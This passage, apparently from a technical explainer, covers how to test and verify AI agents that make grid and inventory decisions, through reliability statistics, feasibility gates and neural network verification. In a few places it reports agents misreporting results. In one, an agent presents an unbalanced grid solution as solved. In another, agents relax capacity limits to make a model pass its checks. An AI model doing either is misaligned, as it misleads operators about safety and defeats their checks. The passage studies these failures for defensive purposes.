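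Simple rules can also beat agents at grid analysis. Operators need to know which pairs of equipment failures would overload the network most. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 worst pairs among 1,035 on a small test grid. Each agent could run exact checks on only 80 pairs, to imitate a large grid where checking every pair is impractical. Across eight versions of the grid, GPT-5.5 found and verified an average of 30% of the worst pairs. A script that ranked pairs of lines by how heavily they were loaded, then checked those at the top, found 52%. The agents had a tool that produced the same ranking, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by working down the list. GPT-5.5's results also varied far more than the script's from one version of the grid to another.

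None of the language models tried to relieve the overloads, although they had a tool for changing generator output. A script that used this tool reduced the overloads' severity by about 8%, which shows why a test needs a simple script as a baseline. The test grid leaves out voltage problems, and GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model, so these results do not show what the best agents can do on a real network.

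### What a clean record proves

Suppose the center's agent completes 30 simulated runs without a failure. If the true chance of failure in each run is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

For 30 runs the bound is 9.5%. An agent that fails in almost one run in ten would still pass all 30 about 5% of the time. Drug safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

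The rule also applies to the highest cost in a test. Qwen-3 4B's highest cost in 30 Beer Games was $2,847. This is a poor estimate of the worst that can happen, because we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 9.5% of further games would cost more.

In this calculation, n is the number of independent runs, not decisions. Each 25-week Beer Game contains 100 orders, but an early mistake affects many later ones, so the game counts as a single trial. To show that the agent breaks a limit in fewer than 1% of years, the center needs about 300 simulated years without a breach, or 109,500 orders. At ten seconds an order, this takes almost 13 days on one copy of the agent, or about a day on 13 copies. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the center needs about 470 runs in total.

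Such a test is feasible, but it provides evidence only about the simulated center. If the simulator draws each day's demand independently, even a million simulated years will contain no epidemic that raises demand for weeks. The simulator also delivers every order after exactly five days unless someone programs it otherwise. Testers can reduce the number of runs by deliberately sampling rare conditions, but they still have to think of those conditions first.

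### Failures too rare to wait for

Some systems have to be far more reliable than the center's agent. Civil aircraft systems are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years.

Two papers from 1993 explain why better statistics cannot remove the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years.

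They also identify an exception that matters for logistics. A system that makes decisions rarely can be tested much faster than real time. The table gives the average testing time before one failure appears, assuming the system only just meets the same target and each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system decides | Average testing time before one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
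| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

An agent that places one order a day is therefore much easier to test than one that steers a vehicle. A language model that takes ten seconds per order would take 132 years to test instead of 1.3, but 1,000 copies running in parallel could finish in about seven weeks. Butler and Finelli warn that systems that make decisions less often usually take longer over each one, and that someone must also check whether each answer was right.

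Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how far a clean record supports a forecast. If a program has run for T hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

T / (T + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Strong confidence over a long period requires either testing for even longer or already having good reasons to trust the program before testing.

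Finding and fixing faults also improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examine, the estimated average time between failures grew 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost 12-fold. This happens because the faults that often cause failures show up early, leaving those that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

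When developers fix a program, they must decide whether its earlier test results still count. If we again assume no prior knowledge of how often it fails, a program that handles 4,602 requests without failure has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly and a 90% chance of handling the next 500. If it instead fails after 1,000 correct answers, its developers may want to repair it and restart the count at zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes an existing, more cautious approach, which keeps the failure on record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. The program then needs about 8,200 more correct answers, instead of 4,602, to have the same 99% chance of handling the next 46 requests correctly.

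Test runs without failures are also weak evidence once the system has been updated. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes to a driving system can alter its behavior enough that earlier evidence no longer represents it. For a language-model agent, such changes include a new model version from the supplier or an edit to the prompt. The center should record the exact version of everything it tests and repeat the tests when any part changes.

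### Using earlier evidence, and what driverless mileage shows

Assessors rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. They may have inspected its design or proved that its emergency stop works. Bayesian statistics combines such a prior belief with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the system's failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then searches all the detailed beliefs that fit this statement and uses the least favorable one. After n clean miles, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required level p, which must be higher than ε, is at least

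θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

American drivers average roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With p set to that rate, the 3/n rule requires about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does better. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the car causes at most one death in 10 billion miles, the formula requires only about 69 million miles. If the assessor is 50% sure, it requires about 273 million, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the prior belief.

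In Zhao and colleagues' example, one death during testing raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the ordinary method would require about 435 million. Their method also needs a lower limit on the failure rate, because even a perfect driving program cannot prevent every mechanical failure, and the example sets this limit at one death in a million billion miles. The cautious method requires so many more miles after a death because a good car might be almost perfect, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

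The assessor therefore needs solid grounds for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for them in simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. At the medical center, the equivalent would be evidence that the gate and the fallback work, since both are far simpler than the agent.

All these calculations also depend on how closely the test resembles later use. They usually treat each mile or request as an independent draw from the same conditions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make an assessment far too optimistic. If most of a long test repeats similar, easy conditions, software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass. Salako and Zhao therefore include the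 assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation, which weakens the conclusion that a failure-free record supports.

Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, when Zhao and colleagues wrote. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the 3/n rule would only have shown a rate below 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human average. Driverless fleets have driven much farther since then, but even 200 million miles without a death would only show a rate below 1.5 per 100 million, and one death would raise that bound to 2.4. Fleets need several hundred million miles to show by mileage alone that their death rate is below the human average, and more if deaths occur.

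Mileage is much more informative about common accidents. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once every million miles, three million miles without one are enough to show that a driverless car has it less often. A large fleet can measure such rates even if some crashes occur. But a low rate of minor collisions does not prove a low rate of deaths, because the two may have different causes. A fall in *disengagements*, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the car, does not prove a low rate of deaths either, and Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on that trend.

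The results are also specific to the places and software versions in which the fleet collected them. Years of safe driving on dry, wide streets are little evidence that a car will drive safely in snow. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rate as new and unknown after a car moves to another country or its driving software is thoroughly retrained. The old record then helps only as far as the assessor can justify a link between the old and new rates, which is one reason to release an agent in stages.

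## Checking that a proposed decision is feasible

Even if tests show that the distribution center's agent rarely proposes an order that breaks a limit, any particular order could still break one. A gate therefore has to check each order before the supplier receives it. Engineers call this arrangement "propose, then certify".

Suppose the center has 500 units on hand and 600 on order, and the agent proposes to order 250 more. The check has four steps:

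1. The agent submits the order as a structured record, with fields for the product, quantity, supplier and date. The gate rejects the record if a field is missing or the quantity is not a whole number.
2. The gate reads the stock and the open orders from the center's records, which have to be correct for the check to mean anything.
3. The gate tests every hard limit. The stock position would be 500 + 600 + 250 = 1,350, which is 150 over the storage limit. The order is also 70 over the dock limit of 180. The reserve limit holds, because 1,350 − 750 = 600, well above 150.
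4. The gate approves the order, repairs it or rejects it, and records the reason.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) defines the result of a feasibility check as a pass-or-fail flag plus a number for each condition that gives the size of any breach. A proposal passes only if every number is within its tolerance. The paper also requires each figure in the model's answer to match the solver's figure, since a model can run the right calculation and then misreport the result.

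### What the gate has to calculate

The center's limits are linear, meaning that each one restricts a sum of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. To check a complete decision, the gate substitutes the decision's values into each limit and tests whether the limit holds, which takes a fraction of a second even with thousands of limits. Requiring some quantities to be whole numbers, as mixed-integer problems do, adds almost no work to the check.

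Checking is harder when the agent leaves part of the decision open. If it chooses how many units each of 40 hospitals receives but not which truck carries them, the gate must check whether any loading plan works. This is a mixed-integer problem, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices. If the solver runs out of time without finding a plan, the gate should reject the decision because it hasn't been shown to be feasible.

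A plan that covers several days needs a check for each day. Suppose the agent proposes to order 100 units on each of the next three mornings, starting from a stock position of 1,100. If hospitals take 100 units a day, every order brings the position to 1,200 and the plan passes. If they take nothing on the first day, the second order would bring it to 1,300, which exceeds the storage limit. The gate must therefore test the storage limit against the lowest plausible demand and the reserve limit against the highest. It could also approve only the first order and check again the next morning.

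In a larger example from Rojas and colleagues, a charging site for electric cars plans a day in 96 steps of 15 minutes. Each car can charge only while parked and only up to its own maximum power, and the whole site may draw no more than 50 kW. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote schedules whose daily peak averaged 77 kW. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a peak of 28 kW but left 265 kWh of requested energy undelivered, compared with 28 kWh under the best possible schedule. When the researchers let the models pass the request to a solver, both matched the best schedule on all 20 test days.

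Power grids need a nonlinear check, because the agent sets the generators but physics determines how much power each line carries. In an alternating-current (AC) grid, the power entering at connection point i is

P(i) = V(i) × Σⱼ V(j) [G(i,j) cos(θ(i) − θ(j)) + B(i,j) sin(θ(i) − θ(j))],

where V is the voltage, θ is the voltage's phase angle, and G and B describe the electrical properties of the network. A similar equation covers reactive power, which moves back and forth in the grid and affects voltage. A power-flow solver guesses the unknown voltages and angles, measures how far the equations are from balancing, and corrects the guess until the error is negligible. The gate can then compare each voltage with its permitted range, often 95% to 105% of the nominal value, and each line's flow with its rating. Sometimes the solver finds no solution even though one exists, but the gate should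 still reject the decision.

A model's own estimate is no substitute for this calculation. Rojas and colleagues had GPT-5.5 estimate the state of a test grid with 118 connection points. The model's estimates were off by an average of only 0.7% of the nominal value for voltages, but by 99 MW for line flows. With access to a solver, its average error in line flows was 0.0025 MW.

### Retrying, projecting and building the limits in

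The simplest response to the order for 250 is to reject it, list the limits it breaks and ask the agent to try again. If each proposal is feasible with probability p and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The best model on ConstraintBench reached 65%, at which five tries would all fail 0.5% of the time. In practice the tries are not independent, because a model that fails to count goods in transit once will probably do so again.

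Each retry also gives a flawed gate another chance to approve an unsafe proposal. If the gate approves 10% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of approving at least one out of five. The center should therefore limit the number of tries and let the fallback place the order once they run out.

Rojas and colleagues tested retrying on 39 simulated grid cases, most of them with faults such as overloaded lines. GPT-4o cleared every violation in three cases with one attempt and no simulator, and in 17 cases with up to 50 rounds and a simulator to check each action. It succeeded in 8 of 13 cases on a grid with 14 connection points and 3 of 13 on one with 57, while the average number of tool calls rose from 13 to about 43.

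*Projection* replaces the proposal with the nearest feasible decision:

q* = the z in F that minimizes ‖z − q‖²,

where q is the proposal, F is the set of feasible decisions, and ‖z − q‖ is the distance between the two. At the center, the storage limit leaves room for 100 units and the reserve limit already holds, so F is every whole number from 0 to 100. The nearest to 250 is 100.

Projection replaces an infeasible decision with the nearest feasible one. If the decision is a single number outside its permitted range, projection moves it to the nearest limit. For many quantities with linear limits, projection is a standard optimization problem that solvers usually handle quickly, though requiring whole numbers can make it much slower. For an AC power grid, a solver may return a feasible decision that is not the nearest one, or fail to find any feasible decision.

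The nearest feasible decision also may not be the cheapest. Suppose an agent proposes 100 MW from one generator and 60 MW from another when demand is 150 MW and losses are negligible. Projection cuts each generator's output by 5 MW. If the first generator burns more expensive fuel, cutting its output by the full 10 MW would be cheaper.

Designers can instead build the limits into the model, so that it rarely or never produces an infeasible decision. At the center, the agent could choose a fraction u between 0 and 1, and software could turn it into an order:

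q = lowest feasible order + u × (highest feasible order − lowest feasible order),

rounded to a whole number. Every value of u then gives a feasible order, provided that one exists. More complex decisions need other techniques:

- An *optimization layer* is a final stage of a neural network that solves a small optimization problem, often a projection. The network learns with this stage in place, so training takes the correction into account.
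- *Constrained decoding* blocks any piece of text that would break a rule while a language model is writing its answer.
- *Completion and correction* has a network choose some of the quantities and calculates the rest from equations that must hold, such as power balance. It then adjusts the result in small steps until the other limits hold as well.

Constrained decoding can turn an infeasible decision into a feasible but unintended one. Suppose a model writes an order quantity one digit at a time and the software permits only 0 to 100. A model that would otherwise write 250 writes 2 and then 5, but the software blocks the 0, so the order becomes 25. The technique works well for formats and simple ranges. A limit on the sum of 96 numbers is much harder to enforce, because at every step the software has to check whether the remaining numbers can still complete a feasible plan.

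| Method | What it guarantees | Work for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reject and retry | No infeasible decision passes a correct gate, but every try may fail | One model call and one check per try |
| Projection | A feasible decision, if the solver finds one | One optimization problem |
| Optimization layer | The same, for the limits in the layer | One optimization problem, in training as well as in use |
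| Constrained decoding | The right format and simple ranges | A check on each piece of text |
| Completion and correction | The equations hold, and the other limits usually do | One set of equations and several correction steps |

Dai and colleagues favor another way of building in limits. Their generator starts from a random point and moves it along a path dx/dt = v(x, t), where v sets the direction and speed at each moment. If designers can choose v so that no path leaves the feasible region, every result is feasible. They present this as a design pattern and do not claim that it performs better than other methods. The paths are continuous, so the center would still have to round the result to whole units and check it again.

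### Why a feasible order can still be a bad one

Projection reduces the order from 250 to 100, which passes every check. But the fallback would order nothing, because the stock position of 1,100 is above the fallback's target of 900. Ordering 100 leaves the center with enough stock for 12 days of average demand and no spare storage. If the stock record is one unit too low, the order will push stock over the storage limit.

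The agent may have calculated 250 by subtracting the 500 units on the shelf from the 750 that the reserve calculation allows for six days of demand. If so, it ignored the 600 units on order. If it repeats this mistake every morning, projection will keep cutting its order to fit the remaining space. The center will then stay full, and more of the drug may expire, even though the gate never approves an infeasible order.

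The gate should therefore record the size of each correction and treat a large one as a sign that something is wrong. The center could accept corrections of up to 20 units and use the fallback for anything larger. The order for 250 needs a correction of 150, so the center would use the fallback and order nothing that day. The 20-unit threshold is a judgment, and the center could set it by replaying past proposals and comparing the corrected orders with the fallback's.

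### Two agents that check their work on a simulated grid

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory that answers engineers' questions about a power grid. A language model interprets the request and calls a solver, which finds the cheapest generator settings that satisfy the AC power flow equations and the grid's operating limits. The system then checks that the solver finished and that power balances to within a very small tolerance. All six language models tested succeeded on the grid with 118 connection points.

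A log in the paper's appendix shows why success needs a strict definition. The solver reported a solution for this grid, and the agent presented it as solved, with no voltage or line limits broken. But the generators produced 3,868 MW, 374 MW less than the demand of 4,242 MW. The agent noted the gap and suggested that the two totals might not be comparable, which could be true. An engineer reading the answer can investigate, but a gate that controls real generators should reject any solution that fails the balance check.

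Correct calculations can also give an incomplete answer. Jin and colleagues used the same six models to identify which single line failures would be most serious. Five models listed the same five lines, with a worst overload of 137% of a line's rating. GPT-5 mini listed a slightly different set, with a worst overload of 165%. The solver computes each case the model submits, but someone also has to check that the model submitted every relevant case.

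*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), built at the University of Toronto and Concordia University, analyzes a grid as GridMind does, but also tests repairs. A language model plans actions such as opening a switch, adding a battery or cutting some customers' supply. Other components carry out the plan on a simulated copy of the grid and rerun the power-flow calculation. If the plan doesn't improve the grid, the system restores the earlier state and generates a new plan.

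Four of the six models tested cleared every violation in every scenario, on grids with up to 69 connection points. The two smallest models succeeded in 63% and 44% of cases. The researchers did not compare the repairs with the best possible ones, so an agent could count as successful after cutting off more customers than necessary. They instructed the model to try switches first, then batteries, and to cut supply last, but the final check does not enforce this order. A plan that is easy to undo in a simulation may be impossible to undo on a real grid, so the check has to come before the real action.

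### When a language model writes the limits

Every method so far depends on the limits in the gate being correct. Language models increasingly write these limits by translating a manager's description into equations and code for a solver. If the model translates the description incorrectly, the solver's certificate is valid only for the problem as coded, not for the one the manager described.

Suppose a manager writes that "the store holds 1,200 units", and the model translates this into I + q ≤ 1,200, which repeats the earlier mistake of omitting the units on order. With 500 units on hand and 600 on order, an order of 150 would pass this check. It would also pass the dock limit and fall within the agent's authority, so no buyer would see it. The stock position would reach 1,250, 50 over the limit.

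Such errors are common even in recent models. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 31 planning tasks from consulting projects that had cost clients a total of $3.68 million. The models received the clients' original documents and could ask a simulated client questions. A hidden program then checked their plans against the real requirements.

| Model | Share of attempts that met every requirement | Quality of the feasible plans, compared with the experts' |
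|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 101% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77% | 100% |
| Hy3 | 45% | 97% |

When the models produced a feasible plan, it was about as good as the experts' plan. They failed mostly by breaking a requirement, often because they had set up the wrong problem. Fixed constraints accounted for 43% of Claude Opus 5's errors. The models asked 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any solver code, so they seldom went back to the client when a result looked odd. Newer models may do better, but a gate whose limits are wrong in even one project out of eight would be unacceptable.

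Running the code does not reveal most of these errors. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that returning the solver's error messages to the model helps with only the 21% to 31% of failures that are pure coding errors. It also cites an extreme result from a method called ReLoop. On problems that combined several requirements, a solver found a feasible solution for 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs, but only 0.5% of the programs described the right problem.

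ReLoop tests for missing limits by changing a number to see whether the answer changes. At the center, engineers could lower the storage capacity from 1,200 to 1,000. The correct check would then reject every order, because the stock position is already 1,100. The faulty check would still allow up to 180 units, which shows that it does not apply the storage limit properly.

A more exact approach is used in *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes the same problem both as mathematics and as code, and a logic solver searches for any decision that one version allows and the other forbids. If the mathematics included the units on order and the code left them out, the search could return the order for 150. If the solver proves that no such decision exists, the two versions allow the same decisions.

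Zhang and colleagues used these exact comparisons to measure how well two other methods detect mismatches. ReLoop flagged 9.5% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the matching pairs. Opt-Verifier, which relies on a language model's judgment, flagged 87% of the mismatches but also 58% of the matching pairs. This test favors ORSMT because neither of the other methods was built for exactly this task.

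The two versions can match and still be wrong, for example if the model overlooks a requirement in the manager's description and leaves it out of both. On 18,204 outputs from older Qwen2.5 models, ORSMT's repairs raised the share with matching mathematics and code from 43% to 88%, but the share that also gave the correct answer rose only from 25% to 40%. Large problems are also difficult for the exact search, which settled only 4 of the 14 problems with 1,000 or more constraints within ten seconds.

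Another safeguard is to have the language model list every quantity in the description before it writes any equations. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), software rejects an optimization model that leaves out a listed quantity or uses an unlisted one, before any solver runs. This check would catch an optimization model that never uses the storage capacity, but it could miss the center's error because the units on order still appear in the reserve limit.

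The center has few hard limits, and they rarely change. People can write them once, test them with orders that should pass and orders that should fail, and store them where the agent can't change them. A language model could help draft the limits, but having it rewrite them from a description every morning would add a new source of error.

### Telling the agent which limits conflict

A rejection is more useful if it lists the limits involved. When no feasible decision exists, solvers can compute the set of conflicting limits introduced earlier as an irreducible infeasible subsystem. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple way to find one, called a deletion filter. The program removes one limit at a time, leaving it out if the remaining limits still conflict and otherwise putting it back.

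In the earlier conflict, the reserve limit requires an order of 250, but the dock allows only 180. The filter discards the storage limit because removing it does not resolve the conflict, and keeps the dock and reserve limits because removing either one does.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a widely used solver, notes that a problem can contain many irreducible sets and that tools for finding them generally do not guarantee the smallest. The order for 250, for example, conflicts with the storage limit and, separately, with the dock limit. If the tool reports only the dock limit, the agent may try 180 next, which still breaks the storage limit. For a complete proposal, the gate should instead list every broken limit.

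Even with this feedback, general-purpose language models are poor at repairing planning models. *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) inserted errors into supply chain models and gave 22 language models up to 20 steps to make each one solvable again. On average, they succeeded in 28% of cases, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 54%. Two small models trained for this task succeeded in 97%, so better training can correct much of this weakness.

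A conflicting set shows which limits clash but not which one is wrong. Ao and colleagues warn that an agent may restore feasibility by relaxing a capacity limit until one stage of the supply chain orders ten times what it can handle. About a quarter of the feasible repairs made by the general-purpose models failed checks based on inventory theory. Excluding three models that failed mostly because of formatting, the share was about 13%. At the center, an agent allowed to edit the limits could resolve the conflict by raising the dock limit to 250. The solver would then approve an order for 250, although the dock could still receive only 180.

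## Proving properties of a learned policy before deployment

A gate checks one decision at a time, after the agent has proposed it. Formal verification tries to prove in advance that a policy's output is acceptable for every input in a stated region:

f(x) ∈ F for every x in X,

where f is the policy, X is the region of inputs and F is the set of acceptable outputs. For a network that sets generators, X might be every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of normal, and F every setting within the generators' limits.

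Testing can only sample the input set X, which usually contains infinitely many points. A verifier analyzes all of X at once and either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input for which the property fails), or runs out of time and returns "unknown".

### Bounds, yes-or-no variables and splitting

Verifiers work best on networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so positive numbers pass through and negative ones become zero. Take a network with two such units,

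f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. We want to prove that f is never negative.

*Interval bounds* are the quickest method. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 1. Subtracting the ranges puts f between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because its lower bound combines the first unit's lowest output with the second's highest, and no single input produces both.

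A *mixed-integer encoding* describes the network exactly. The first unit's input is never negative, so its output is simply x₁ + x₂. For the second unit, let z = x₁ − x₂, let a be the output, and let b be a variable that must be 0 or 1. The encoding is

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ U·b, a ≤ z − L·(1 − b),

where L = −1 and U = 1 are the interval bounds on z. Setting b = 1 forces a = z, and setting b = 0 forces a = 0, so b records whether the unit is on. A solver then looks for the smallest possible value of x₁ + x₂ − a. If it is at least 0, the property holds.

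Solvers find that value by *branch and bound*. They first let b take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but less accurate. The lowest value is now −0.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 0 and b = 0.5, where the relaxed problem lets the second unit output 0.5 from an input of 0. This improves on −1 but still proves nothing, so the solver splits the problem in two:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is on, and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is never negative.
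- If x₁ < x₂, the second unit is off, and f = x₁ + x₂, which is never negative either.

The two cases cover every input, so the property is proved. The proof works because x₁ cancels once we write f as a single formula. If we had split the inputs but kept separate intervals for each unit, the first case would still have given −1.

A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off combinations, too many for any solver to try. Fast verifiers therefore propagate linear upper and lower bounds through the network, adjust the slopes to tighten them, and split units into on and off cases only where the bounds are too loose. Many units are always on or always off across the input region being checked, so they need no split.

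### What current tools can verify

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. A property to verify might be that a network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

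The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. They proved 139 and found counterexamples showing that the other 47 were false.

The main part of the competition had 467 networks and 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the questions, or 94%. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

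| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controller for a small drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-flow networks | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, so size is not the only difficulty. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, which keeps the input region small. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The people who set the transformer questions also removed those that a basic method could settle. The overall 94% is a poor forecast of results on a new network, because the participants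 voted on which benchmarks to include and could tune their tools to them.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organizers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers against NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one against the winner. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than any other tool. This may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, and this benchmark contains few properties known to be false, which would expose an error. The organizers counted no errors against the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months.

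Having a verification tool output a proof that a second program can check is a better safeguard than trusting the tool. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) describes such a checker, which has itself been proved correct. The competition's organizers hope to eventually require every tool to produce checkable proofs.

### Worst cases in power-flow networks

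Grid operators repeatedly solve the AC optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator settings that satisfy the power-flow equations and every operating limit. A neural network can approximate the solution thousands of times faster, but it may violate a limit. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) studied DC optimal power flow, a simpler version with linear equations. It used a mixed-integer encoding of the trained networks to compute their exact worst-case violations, which could be substantial. In 18 of 35 evaluations, the worst generator violation occurred at the one generator that makes up any difference between predicted supply and demand. An engineer can respond, for example, by leaving that generator more spare capacity.

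Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks to solve the full AC problem on grids with up to 793 connection points. The networks predict the voltage at every point, and simple formulas then give the line flows and generator outputs. The researchers tested each network on 5,000 load patterns, then used α,β-CROWN to prove an upper bound on the worst violation for all loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. They trained a second set of networks with an added penalty on a quickly computed upper bound on the worst violation.

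The table shows how far a voltage could go outside its permitted range, as a percentage of nominal voltage.

| Connection points | Ordinary training: worst in tests | Ordinary training: proven bound | Worst-case training: worst in tests | Worst-case training: proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 344% | 0% | 13% |
| 118 | 3% | 132% | 2% | 38% |
| 300 | 13% | 273% | 8% | 37% |
| 793 | 1% | 5,300% | 5% | 35% |

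The true worst case lies between the test result and the proven bound. For the ordinary network on the largest grid, that means between 1% and 5,300%, a range too wide to help an operator. Much of this gap probably comes from loose bounds, since the verifier had at most 300 seconds per bound on the larger grids. Worst-case training narrows the range to between 5% and 35%, but a 35% violation would still be far too large on a grid whose voltages have to stay within about 5% of nominal.

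The method proved that one neural network, on the 57-point grid, does not overload any line for any input in the region. Generator limits are easier to enforce than voltage and line-flow limits because software can cut an excessive generator setting back to its limit. Voltages and line flows follow from the physics, so nobody can correct them directly.

These results are not directly comparable with the competition's 68 out of 69, which looks much stronger. The competition covers small changes around a known load pattern and tests only whether violations stay below a chosen tolerance. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range of loads, the bounds stayed high for the networks in the table but fell almost to zero for another type of network, which predicts generator settings directly. An operator may therefore have to accept a narrow range of loads to get a strong guarantee.

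### Following the whole loop

A policy can make an acceptable decision at every step and still lead the operation into an unsafe state. *Reachability analysis* starts with a set of possible states, applies the policy and a model of the operation, and calculates a set containing every state that could come next. It repeats this for each later step and checks that no set includes an unsafe state.

The medical center's fallback is simple enough to analyze by hand. If P is the stock position in the morning, the fallback orders

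q = max(0, 900 − P),

which is a single ReLU unit. Suppose P is between 720 and 1,200. Interval bounds put q between 0 and 180, which proves the dock limit. They put P + q between 720 and 1,380, which proves neither the reserve limit of 900 nor the storage limit of 1,200. Splitting at 900 proves both. If P is at most 900, the position after ordering is exactly 900. If P is above 900, the fallback orders nothing, and the position stays between 900 and 1,200.

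Hospitals then take between 0 and 180 units, so the next morning's position is again between 720 and 1,200. Because this is the range we started with, the same argument applies to every later day. Under the center's assumptions, the fallback therefore never breaks a limit, which no amount of simulation could establish.

Larger systems are rarely this easy to verify, because each calculated set of reachable states is usually somewhat larger than the true one, and the excess can grow at every step until the set includes unsafe states that the system would never reach. Zheng and colleagues still cite successes with small networks, including a learned emergency-braking controller that researchers verified together with a model of the car.

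The drone controller in the competition was trained together with a second function, which provides another way to cover the whole loop. This function works like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If its value falls at every step throughout a region, the drone must settle at its target. The winner proved 68 such properties, each for a different part of the region, and refuted 12.

### What a proof can miss

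A proof of this kind for a whole large language model is far out of reach, partly because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-fragment prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one, and that practical verification needs a more structured set of inputs.

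The center could restrict its agent's prompt to a fixed sentence containing only the stock position, which would leave 1,201 possible prompts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the center could check them all in under four hours, at ten seconds each. But if the prompt also listed the stock on hand and five open orders separately, there would be more than 100 trillion combinations, and checking them all at the same rate would take tens of millions of years.

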